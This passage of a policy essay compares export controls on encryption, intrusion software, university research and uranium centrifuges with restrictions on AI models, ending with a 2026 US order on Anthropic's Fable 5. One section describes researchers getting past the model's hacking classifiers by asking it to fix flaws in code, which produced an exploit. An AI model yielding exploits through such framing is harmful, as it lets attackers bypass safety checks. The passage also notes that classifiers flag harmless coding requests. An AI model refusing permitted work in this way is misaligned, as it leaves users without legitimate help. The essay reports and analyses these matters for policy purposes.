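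The Commerce Department received more than 250 comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, because its engineers discuss flaws across borders in emails, bug reports and meetings. Under the deemed export rule, even a conversation with a foreign colleague in the same office could require one. Companies that sell penetration-testing tools also objected. These tools attack a customer's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses, so they have to get past the same defences that a criminal would.

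Officials replied that they didn't intend to restrict finding or reporting flaws. But a company's lawyers have to go by the wording of a rule, and the wording covered much of what researchers need to explain when they report a flaw. In 2015, HP withdrew from running a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because complying with the controls in Japan was difficult. Such contests pay researchers to reveal flaws so that manufacturers can fix them.

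The Commerce Department promised a second draft of its rule in July 2015. By early 2016 the US government had accepted that rewriting the domestic rule wouldn't be enough, and it decided to ask the other Wassenaar members to change the control list entry.

### The exemptions of 2017

Security experts joined the American delegation to the Wassenaar Arrangement talks, including Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's programme for paying people who find bugs. In December 2017 the members agreed that the control on intrusion software technology would not apply to vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. A researcher could now explain an exploit to a phone's manufacturer, or to anyone else responsible for fixing the flaw, and a bank under attack could share what it knew with people abroad who were helping to stop it. The members also narrowed the control on software to tools for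 generating, delivering, or commanding and controlling intrusion software, and excluded tools that only install authorised updates.

Attackers and defenders do many of the same things, so a better technical description of intrusion software would not have solved the problem. The members therefore kept the definition, and the exemption depends on who receives the information and why.

The control had some effect on spyware companies. In 2016, Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general permission to sell outside the European Union. But governments that wanted spyware could still buy it from NSO Group, whose exports were licensed by Israel, which is not a Wassenaar member.

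Anthropic's classifier has the same difficulty with code for distributed training. The company has so far responded mainly by changing the list of restricted tasks. The Wassenaar experience suggests that the company will also need exemptions based on users and their purposes, such as one for people who test models for safety.

Such an exemption would be harder for Anthropic to run. A researcher can decide that the Wassenaar exemption applies and send the email, knowing that a false claim could lead to a criminal investigation years later. Anthropic can do little more than close the account of a user who lies about a project, so it would have to check users before giving them access.

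Hacking tools resemble a hosted model more than PGP does in one respect, because customers continue to depend on the seller. Manufacturers fix the flaws that spyware relies on, so customers need a steady supply of new exploits, and a seller can seriously disrupt their operations by cutting it off. But the seller usually can't see each use of the tool, whereas Anthropic's classifier reads every request before Claude answers it.

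Anthropic can also correct its mistakes much faster. The Wassenaar members took four years to fix the wording, and the United States didn't put its version into force until March 2022. But the Commerce Department asked for comments on its 2015 draft first, so no American researcher ever needed a licence under it, while Fable 5's users learned about the hidden limits on the day they took effect.

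## Foreign colleagues and open publication: export rules in universities

The deemed export rule that made Peter Junger worry about his foreign students applies to science and engineering as well as encryption. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces it as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Most American academics rarely have to think about it, because the government exempts research they intend to publish. Europe has a narrower exemption, and in 2012 the Dutch government required a virologist to get an export licence before publishing a paper on bird flu.

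### What counts as a deemed export

Suppose a doctoral student from China works in an American laboratory that tests carbon fibre for aircraft. A manufacturer sponsors the project, and one of its engineers shows her the furnace temperatures and timings that produce the company's strongest fibre. The government controls exports of the know-how for making fibre that strong. If the company has no licence, the engineer has illegally exported it to China, although neither of them has left the laboratory.

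The rule covers technology and source code, but BIS excludes object code. The furnace settings count as technology, unlike a chemistry textbook, because the company needs them to produce a controlled item. According to Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*, a release includes spoken and written exchanges, and also letting a foreign person inspect something that reveals the technology. Reading the settings off the furnace's screen would therefore be a release to the student, but just walking past the furnace would not.

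The University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports* defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a US person, including foreign companies and governments. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explains that the rule does not cover permanent residents or naturalised citizens, so the engineer can show the student the settings once she has her green card.

For everyone else, BIS goes by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. It treats a researcher who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen as Canadian, and sharing technology with Canadians rarely requires a licence. The separate rules for weapons are stricter. Under them, a release counts as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*.

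The rule is fairly easy to apply because a university can check a passport in minutes. But a passport is weak evidence of whether someone will pass on the furnace settings, and getting a green card doesn't change how likely the student is to do so.

### The exemption for fundamental research

American scientists spent years fighting for their exemption from export rules. Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* traces the dispute to a 1976 Defense Science Board report that urged the government to control know-how more tightly than finished products. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel found that the Soviet Union had obtained a lot of American technology, but very little of it through universities and open publications.

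President Reagan settled the policy in September 1985 with directive NSDD-189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985). He defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, unlike proprietary research and industrial development, which companies or governments usually keep to themselves. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research were to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Officials were supposed to classify any result they thought was too dangerous to share.

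The directive still allowed restrictions based on statutes, including export controls. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that a loophole let the administration keep control. The worry was reasonable, since the government later denied the exemption to encryption software in the 1990s.

BIS's current regulation, *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, excludes the results of such research from the EAR if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. Reagan's directive covered federally funded work, mostly at universities, but the regulation has no such limit, so a company laboratory can qualify too.

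The student's own measurements of how the fibre bends and breaks are results, so the exemption covers them and she can discuss them with anyone. The furnace settings are an input from the sponsor, and they stay controlled even if the whole thesis is published. Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research* warns of the same limit for the equipment, materials and software that researchers use.

The exemption also depends on the manufacturer's sponsorship contract. The manufacturer can review the thesis before publication to remove its own confidential information, or delay it briefly to protect a patent, without affecting the exemption. If it can veto publication for other reasons, the student's measurements lose the exemption until the restriction ends. The measurements also lose it if she and her supervisor decide to keep a result secret and start a company.

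A university can even lose the exemption by being too cautious about who works on a project. Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory in California, tells its staff that a project doesn't qualify if they have accepted limits on the citizenship of the research team. A professor who agrees to a sponsor's request to keep Chinese students off a project may therefore bring the whole project under export control.

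The exemption also lets American professors work with organisations on the Entity List without a licence if the collaboration is limited to fundamental research, according to guidance from BIS. The list names foreign organisations, including some Chinese universities, that generally can't receive American technology without a licence.

### Few licences and very few refusals

BIS received 1,457 applications for deemed exports and similar releases abroad in 2022, up from 924 the year before, according to its *Analysis of U.S. Trade with Taiwan, 2022*. The 2022 total was less than 4% of all its licence applications. American universities had hundreds of thousands of foreign graduate students, so the exemption must have kept nearly all of them out of the licensing system. Some laboratories probably also failed to apply when they should have.

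BIS rarely refuses licences. In 2020 it denied three of 482 applications to release controlled know-how to Chinese nationals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022). BIS can attach conditions to a licence, such as limits on which files an engineer may open, and some employers may not apply because they expect a refusal. But the control can't be keeping much know-how from people who go through the proper channels if BIS refuses fewer than 1% of applications for nationals of the country that worries it most.

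The government deliberately left open the most important gap for AI. In October 2022 it imposed controls on advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them, but exempted deemed exports. A Chinese engineer at an American chip company could therefore see controlled technology that the company could not send to China. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024) reports that officials had concluded that the national security benefit of access to foreign talent outweighed the risk that some of these employees would pass technology to China. BIS also exempted deemed exports from its late 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Taking Stock*.

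The auditors didn't challenge the policy, but they objected to how little BIS did about the risk. BIS relied on companies to restrict access to sensitive files, vet employees and have them sign confidentiality agreements. Senior officials admitted that it had no programme for assessing whether these measures worked, so it knew little about what happened in the laboratories and offices where no licence was required. By contrast, the auditors had found nothing wrong in a sample of 76 approved licences for exports to China.

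BIS at first refused to write a plan for reducing the risk, partly because public comments supported leaving deemed exports out. The auditors pointed out that BIS had never asked the public about such a plan. In August 2024 BIS accepted their recommendation to act and promised more outreach to companies.

By 2023 BIS had assigned an agent to each of 29 academic institutions whose research it considered risky, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2023*. But investigators find it much easier to prove that someone shipped goods than that someone explained a process. Many of the 65 convictions listed in BIS's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025* involve physical goods, such as guns smuggled to Mexico and aircraft parts.

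### The conviction of John Reece Roth

John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, was the defendant in the best-known American prosecution of a professor for sharing research with his students. The case did not involve the deemed export rule. Roth was working on a US Air Force project to steer drones with plasma, an electrically charged gas. Small devices on the wings would create the plasma, changing the airflow over the wings. Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a local company, held the contract and hired Roth as a subcontractor.

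Roth employed two graduate students on the project, one from China and one from Iran. He had planned to keep the Chinese student away from the restricted data by having an American colleague handle it, but the two soon began sharing their results. In 2006 the university's export control officer warned him that the work was restricted. He still took project files on a lecture trip to China and had a paper sent there through a Chinese professor's email account.

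Because the data concerned a military drone, it came under the State Department's arms rules, which also treat showing technical data to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Those rules have their own exemption for fundamental research, but the Air Force contract restricted who could see the data. A jury convicted Roth in September 2008 of conspiracy, wire fraud and 15 violations of the Arms Export Control Act. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

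Roth argued that he hadn't known the data was on the Munitions List. In 2011 the Sixth Circuit upheld his conviction, ruling that prosecutors had to prove he knew his conduct was illegal, but not that he knew which list the data was on. They also didn't need to show that China or Iran had gained anything from it.

The university's warning made Roth's case much easier to prosecute than most. A professor who gets no warning and sincerely misjudges where fundamental research ends is unlikely to go to prison. Still, the case probably made most academics who followed it more careful about whom they hired for military projects, and the easiest precaution is to hire Americans.

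### The Dutch export licence for a bird flu paper

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his group had produced an H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers use ferrets because the animals catch and spread the disease much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever passed from one person to another. Fouchier's group had introduced a few mutations and then passed the virus from ferret to ferret until it could spread without the researchers' help.

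That December an American advisory board recommended that *Science* leave key details out of Fouchier's paper, and that *Nature* do the same with a similar study led from the University of Wisconsin. The board withdrew its objections in March 2012 after seeing revised versions. But Dutch officials said Fouchier also needed an export licence, because sending the final manuscript to *Science*, an American journal, would take know-how about a controlled virus out of the European Union. He threatened to publish without one, then applied under protest. The Dutch government granted the licence within days, and *Science* published the paper in June.

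The Wisconsin group didn't have this problem, because American export law exempts research that scientists intend to publish. The EU rules exempt information that is already public. They also exempt basic scientific research, which must be done mainly to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles and be "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". A Dutch scientist's intention to publish therefore doesn't exempt the research, and publishing it may itself count as an export.

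Erasmus went to court to establish that Fouchier had never needed a licence. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled for the government. The judges thought that making the virus spread through the air was a practical aim, and they read the exemption narrowly because the law was meant to stop the spread of biological weapons. They also rejected the argument that Fouchier had used only published methods, since he had combined them to make something new.

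In July 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling on procedural grounds, because Erasmus had received its licence and no longer had a legal interest in the dispute. The judges did not decide whether the work was basic research, so European virologists still did not know when they needed a licence.

The Haarlem court's interpretation would be hard to apply. Fouchier wanted to know which changes let a flu virus spread between mammals, which is a basic question about viruses. To answer it, he had to make a virus that could spread that way. Much experimental science works like this, and a court can describe the same experiment as seeking knowledge or as making something.

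The licence probably did not improve security. The government approved the whole paper, and any expert who had heard Fouchier's talk seven months earlier already knew the experiment could succeed. A refusal would have withheld the list of mutations, at least for a while, but the Wisconsin paper was about to describe another way to get a similar result.

### What universities and companies have lost

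The evidence of delay is stronger than the evidence of lost research. BIS took an average of 62 days to process a licence in 2025, compared with 38 in fiscal year 2023. In a July 2026 letter to the head of BIS, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) blamed major delays on the loss of about a fifth of the Commerce Department's staff, and cited reports that BIS was holding some routine applications indefinitely. BIS says in its annual report that 62 days is about the same as in 2024 and well within the legal limit of 90. Both comparisons are accurate, but they use averages for all licences, and deemed exports may take more or less time. A company could cope with a two-month wait for a permanent employee, but the same wait would take up most of a student's ten-week summer placement.

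Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, reports that 35% of the 20 companies in a US-China Business Council survey, or seven companies, had experienced delays with deemed export licences. Some described trouble recruiting foreigners and staffing research projects. The complaints are believable, but the sample is small and the council represents businesses that want easier trade with China, so the survey can't show how common these problems are.

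The harm to universities is harder to see because it is mostly projects that never start and so never appear in licence applications. Stanford, for example, generally refuses research contracts that require secrecy or exclude people by citizenship. This protects its foreign students and its exemption from export rules, but it also means that a company with controlled know-how will take the project to a laboratory with fewer foreigners, or do the work itself.

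The benefit of the rules is uncertain. When the student with the carbon fibre finishes her doctorate, she can take home everything she learned from fundamental research. If she saw the furnace settings under a licence, passing them to an employer in China would be a new export and probably illegal. But to enforce this, BIS would have to find out about a conversation in a Chinese factory, perhaps years later. It doesn't even assess how well companies control access inside the United States, so it can hardly know how much leaks after people leave.

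Stricter rules could make this leakage worse. Companies warned BIS that licensing deemed exports of chip technology would force them to remove experienced employees. A Chinese engineer who loses a job at an American chip company may well join a Chinese competitor and bring their knowledge with them. Officials had a good argument for leaving deemed exports out of the chip controls, even if they should have monitored the results.

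### An exemption for AI research

A university group that trains a language model and publishes the code would easily fit the American exemption. But the leading AI developers no longer publish how they train their best models. Because that work is proprietary, the exemption would mainly protect research some distance from the frontier, which might suit a government trying to slow frontier development.

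Safety researchers would have more reason to complain. Outside evaluators who test a model before its release often sign an agreement about what they may reveal. If the developer can veto their report, the findings fall outside the exemption, even if the evaluators wanted to publish everything. The evaluators could keep the exemption by letting the developer remove only its own confidential information, but a developer worried about bad publicity might not agree.

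The European test, which depends on whether research has a practical aim, would be worse for AI researchers. Nearly everyone who trains models has such an aim, and someone writing a faster kernel obviously does. Intent to publish is a better test because an official or a company can check a published paper.

Copying the American exemption exactly would not help a researcher whose request Fable 5's classifier has flagged, because the exemption covers the results of research and Claude's help is an input. Anthropic would need to exempt the help itself, for instance by giving a group unrestricted access for a year on condition that it publishes its training code by the end. A dishonest group could publish something minor and withhold the rest, though that would be harder to do a second time.

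The larger difficulty is that publication helps everyone. Reagan's officials knew that Soviet scientists read American journals, but accepted this because they thought open science helped the United States more than it helped its rivals. An AI developer that only wants to stay ahead could reason the same way. This reasoning doesn't work for a developer that wants to slow the whole field, because a published method for training models more cheaply would speed up every developer that used it.

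## Uranium centrifuges: know-how that was stolen, carried abroad and rediscovered

Nobody has measured how long export rules delay the foreign researchers they cover. Delays are easier to date for the gas centrifuge, a machine for enriching uranium. The United States began trying to keep centrifuges from other countries in 1954, and by 2012 at least twenty countries had built or acquired them. Some used captured or hired experts, some copied stolen drawings, and some developed the technology independently.

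### Why drawings were not enough

Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, mixed with a little of the lighter uranium-235. Most power stations need a higher share of uranium-235, and bombs need a much higher one. A gas centrifuge spins uranium in gas form so fast that the uranium-238 tends to collect near the wall, which lets engineers draw off gas richer in uranium-235. Each machine raises the share only slightly, so a plant links many of them in a cascade. Two physicists suggested the method in 1919, but the machines have to spin for long periods without breaking, and engineers learn to build them largely by practice. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, gave up on centrifuges in 1944 partly because the trial machines kept failing.

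Sociologists call the unwritten part of know-how tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) describes it as embodied in people "rather than words, equations, or diagrams". Most people who can ride a bicycle couldn't write instructions that would be enough to get a beginner riding. Scientists have the same difficulty. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis) reports that Berkeley physicists published many papers on the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, but other laboratories often couldn't build one without hiring someone from the Berkeley group.

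### Gernot Zippe's journey west

Soviet forces captured Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist, in 1945 and put him to work on centrifuges. By the early 1950s he and his colleagues had made the machine reliable. According to Wellerstein (2012), in *Zippe's Centrifuges*, they did this with a few clever engineering changes, without needing special materials or discovering a great secret. The ideas they used mostly dated from around 1900, so the Americans could have done the same during the war.

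The Soviet Union released Zippe in 1956. American intelligence agents found him, and in 1958 and 1959 he worked at the University of Virginia, showing the Americans how to build his centrifuge. The United States got a reliable centrifuge about 14 years after giving up on its own. The gap was partly because the Americans already had another way to enrich uranium and did little work on centrifuges after the war. But when they wanted to catch up, they brought in someone who had already built one. They also left his project unclassified, so other countries could read his progress reports.

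Some analysts think German scientists sped up the Soviet nuclear weapons effort by as much as five to ten years, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. That estimate covers much more than centrifuges, and Zippe's team succeeded only after the first Soviet bomb test in 1949.

### The secrecy agreement of 1960

Brazil tried to buy three small centrifuges from a West German company in 1954. The Western powers occupying West Germany blocked the sale at American urging, but Brazil got the machines a few years later, after the occupation ended. Burr (2015), who published the declassified records, describes how Senator Albert Gore asked in 1960 whether Brazil was really unable to copy the machines. The official in charge of classification at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) reassured him that Brazil could not copy them, because of a "lack of knowledge". The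 export ban had delayed the purchase by only a few years, but the missing know-how still kept Brazil from making its own centrifuges.

That February, Union Carbide, a company working for the AEC, had estimated how long different countries would need to produce uranium for a weapon if they used centrifuges. It gave a highly industrial country such as Sweden about five years and a country with some industry, such as Brazil, about six and a half. A country with very little industry, such as Egypt, would need about eight years and help from an industrial country.

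In 1960 and 1961 the United States persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their new centrifuge research, as Britain already had. The governments couldn't withdraw what scientists had published, so they tried to protect later improvements. Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch work, thought this might succeed because the practical know-how had not become public. John McCone, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, expected secrecy and export controls to work only "for a while", but thought they were worth trying.

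The effort to stop the technology publicized it, just as the investigation of PGP's author publicized PGP. Someone leaked the talks, and in October 1960 the *New York Times* and *Washington Post* ran front-page stories about a cheaper way to make a bomb. American researchers also now needed a security clearance to work on centrifuges. The German scientist Wilhelm Groth warned that state secrecy would discourage research and investment, and he saw only "marginal utility" in it for preventing the spread of weapons.

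Governments also struggled to tell whose know-how was whose. When Britain joined the Dutch and West Germans in a commercial centrifuge project in the late 1960s, the United States threatened to stop sharing nuclear information unless it could check the British design for American secrets. British officials believed the design was their own. But *Hybrid knowledge* (Krige, 2012) shows that British and American engineers had improved the machine together in face-to-face meetings over several years, so neither side could cleanly separate its contribution. The United States eventually accepted the design, according to *More on Centrifuge History* (Wellerstein, 2012). Working out how much of a Chinese model's ability came from Claude is similarly difficult.

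### A. Q. Khan's drawings and his customers

The agreement held for less than 15 years. Abdul Qadeer Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands for Urenco, the British, Dutch and German centrifuge company. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, he copied Urenco's blueprints, took what he had learned home and built the plant that produced the uranium for Pakistan's first bomb. His organisation bought the equipment he needed abroad through secret networks. By 1987 Khan was selling old Pakistani parts and blueprints, so Pakistan probably had working machines within 13 years of the theft, and perhaps much sooner.

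Iran received its first blueprints and parts from Khan's network in 1987. It told inspectors that it had tested machines with small amounts of uranium gas in 1999 and 2002 (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008, *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*). It began testing its first complete cascade in April 2006, 19 years after the first delivery. For just over two of those years, the work was suspended under an agreement Iran had made during negotiations. The early deliveries were apparently of poor quality, and Iran had to work in secret. Even so, Iran had blueprints and still took more than twice as long as Union Carbide had estimated a country with very little industry would need.

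Iraq started its centrifuge programme in the summer of 1987 and made little progress until several German engineers agreed to help. It then built a modified version of an old Urenco design and tested it days before the Gulf War began in January 1991. Khan had also offered to sell to Iraq, but the Iraqis suspected a sting and turned him down. Suspicion can therefore stop know-how from spreading even when a seller is willing, and distrust of Fable 5's hidden limits might have had the same effect.

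| Country | Starting point | Milestone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Captured Zippe, 1945 | Reliable machine, early 1950s | Under 10 years |
| United States | Abandoned its own design, 1944 | Zippe's work in Virginia, 1958–59 | About 14 years |
| Pakistan | Khan's copying, after India's 1974 test | Old parts to sell by 1987 | At most 13 years |
| Iraq | Began its programme, 1987 | Tested a machine, January 1991 | About 3.5 years |
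| Iran | First blueprints and parts, 1987 | First complete cascade, April 2006 | About 19 years |

Iraq's three and a half years aren't comparable with Iran's 19, because Iraq had only tested a machine, which is far short of running a plant. But Iraq's progress after the engineers arrived suggests that experienced people can save a lot of time.

Libya also bought from Khan, but its programme never got far. Dennis doubts that anyone there could have used the complete weapons-making system that Khan had apparently promised. Libya later agreed to dismantle its programme, and most of the equipment went to the United States.

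### Kemp's case against relying on controls

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argued that nearly every country could now build a basic centrifuge of the 1960s type without foreign help or controlled materials. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and the technology the machine requires. He also drew on formerly secret American and British government studies and, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*, interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

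He found that most countries had managed on their own. Jenkins's *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* puts the count at 13 of 20 countries, while Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) puts it at 14. Italy and Sweden were among them, and neither built a bomb.

Kemp attributes this to ordinary industry catching up. A centrifuge programme needed the best manufacturing tools available in the 1950s, but by the 1980s those tools were ordinary. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes his estimate that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant able to supply one bomb a year. Kemp concluded that governments should worry less about access to technology and more about why countries want nuclear weapons.

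He has good evidence that controls usually can't stop a determined and competent country, but weaker evidence on how much time they gain. Italy and Sweden were industrial countries, the kind that Union Carbide had expected to succeed fastest. A country that never started a programme because the controls made it look too difficult wouldn't be among the 21. The directors he interviewed may also have played down foreign help, out of pride or to protect their suppliers.

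Kemp accepts that controls cause some delay. Jenkins reports that Kemp thinks controls force countries to develop centrifuges themselves and spend time fixing problems, and can keep them from building high-performance machines. Kemp also told MIT News that running a research and development programme is still hard. He thought domestic politics and bureaucracy had held back Libya, and possibly Iraq, and that technology controls can make such weaknesses worse.

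### How much does tacit knowledge slow a programme?

MacKenzie and Spinardi studied bomb design, but their argument also applies to centrifuges. They interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of nuclear weapons laboratories and compared the histories of several national programmes. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of an American bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi write in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that Soviet scientists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans when it tried to copy the bomb, even though British scientists had worked on the original.

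These histories show that copying was slow, but not how much of the delay came from missing skills. The Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry in a country the war had wrecked. Dennis gives a simpler example. In 1952 the United States set up a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, whose designers could read everything the first, Los Alamos, had written down. Their first two tests failed. They were trying unfamiliar designs, so inexperience wasn't the only cause, but money, materials and secrecy can't have been the main problem.

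MacKenzie and Spinardi also qualify their argument. Engineers in later programmes can learn from earlier ones how hard the task is, they can bring relevant skills from civilian nuclear power and other industries, and there may be easier ways to make a crude weapon. Dennis similarly thinks that a programme without tacit knowledge will fail more often early on, cost more and take longer, but probably won't stop. The delay gives other governments time for diplomacy.

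That seems about right for centrifuges too. Kemp's count is a strong reason not to expect controls to permanently stop a capable country from developing them. Iran's 19 years suggest that an inexperienced country can lose a decade or more, but it is much less certain how much of that delay came from controls rather than from Iran's own management or a lack of urgency.

### When a model can give the advice

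MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, a collection of essays from the 1990s, remarks that tacit knowledge was a major barrier to putting human knowledge into artificially intelligent machines. It is now much less of a barrier in software engineering. When Claude traced the crash in Anthropic's training jobs, it did work that had needed an experienced engineer. A company without such an engineer used to have to hire one, much as Iraq turned to German centrifuge experts. Now it can ask a model, which can examine the company's code, suggest a fix and try again if the fix fails.

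Withholding a model's help matters more than withholding a document. The Iranians couldn't learn from Khan's drawings why a particular machine had broken. Zippe might have been able to tell them, but he could work in only one place at a time, while a model can advise thousands of teams at once.

The same development makes any single model easier to replace. Few people in the 1950s knew what Zippe knew, but several companies now offer models that can write training code, and some of those models are open-weight. Dennis describes a similar change in biology. Laboratories using PCR, a method of copying DNA, at first depended on a technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers later built the skill into a machine that any laboratory could buy.

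Trial and error can also replace advice, but it takes much more time and money for some tasks than for others. An engineer who builds a bad centrifuge has to make new parts. An agent that writes a slow kernel can try another within minutes, so a rival without the best model's help may soon catch up. Training a model on tens of thousands of chips is more like running a centrifuge plant, because each attempt is slow and expensive and few people have experience of it. If a model can give good advice on such a run, withholding it should delay a rival longer than refusing to write an ordinary GPU kernel. This is a good reason for Anthropic to keep distributed training on its list of restricted work.

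Know-how wasn't enough for Khan, who also had to buy equipment. An AI developer likewise needs chips, which Claude's advice can't supply, though faster kernels can partly make up for a shortage.

Kemp's point about management also applies to AI laboratories. Since Claude has so far helped more with engineering than with research judgement, a badly run laboratory may gain little from its help and so lose little when Anthropic withdraws it. The best-run rivals have experienced engineers and can find substitutes for Claude's help. A restriction probably has the most effect on well-organised teams that are short of people who have trained a frontier model before.

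## The US export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

In June 2026, the United States cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in a single evening. This was possible because Anthropic ran the models as an online service and could stop it at once. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that no government had previously used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. US officials were worried about hacking rather than AI research, but the order is the best evidence so far of what would happen if a state used licences to withhold AI R&D assistance.

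### What Amazon's researchers found

Some of Fable 5's classifiers are meant to stop people from using it to hack computers. Within days of the release on 9 June, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws.

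Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, reported the two sides' conflicting accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described the result as close to a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known.

Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Three less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. If the tests were sound, the order denied foreigners an ability they could get from a Chinese company.

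Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, but it also reports that the Commerce Department's own testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

Some people suspected that the order reflected a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Two weeks later, however, it asked OpenAI to limit the release of a new model, so its concern wasn't limited to Anthropic.

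Neither side mentions AI research in its account. The order was apparently unrelated to the hidden limits on AI development work, which researchers had been arguing about that week.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that, until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restriction, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order took effect immediately and covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

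Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night but kept its older models available. An email address and a payment card don't show whether a user in Chicago is a US citizen, a green card holder or a student on a visa. Checking business users is even harder, because hundreds of employees may use Claude through one company account, and only their employer knows who they are. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality.

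On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign staff and to organisations listed in an annex, including their foreign employees. The listed organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure in the United States. For the next few days, their foreign employees could use Mythos 5, while no American could use Fable 5, the version Anthropic had given more safeguards for public use.

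OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of partners that the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The government had requested this limit but did not order it, though the export order on Anthropic's models gave OpenAI a strong reason to agree.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to catch the technique described in Amazon's report, and the company says the classifier blocks it more than 99% of the time.

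The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. A student who asks Fable 5 to find the bug in a training script is doing much the same thing as Amazon's researchers did, so some AI researchers probably lost help because of the order, even though it was unrelated to AI research.

Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quickly report serious jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), and provide computing power for joint research. Lutnick had kept the right in the June 26 letter to revise the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

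### The letter's legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for a particular kind of transaction. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, can send such a letter confidentially and without public comment. BIS had already used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The procedure is quick because officials don't have to write a rule that works for a whole industry.

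Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 15 CFR 744.22, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. This would suit an order to keep Fable 5 from a Chinese army hacking unit, but it is much harder to see how it justifies a ban that also covered civilians in countries such as Denmark. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for applying the provision to every foreign person, though the law firm thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding of risk some factual basis.

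The second, 50 USC 4817, comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It fits Fable 5 better because it allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. But it also sets out a process for identifying those technologies, with public notice and consultation among agencies. Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed that process and whether Commerce had tested other models against the same standard. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, reproduces their letter.

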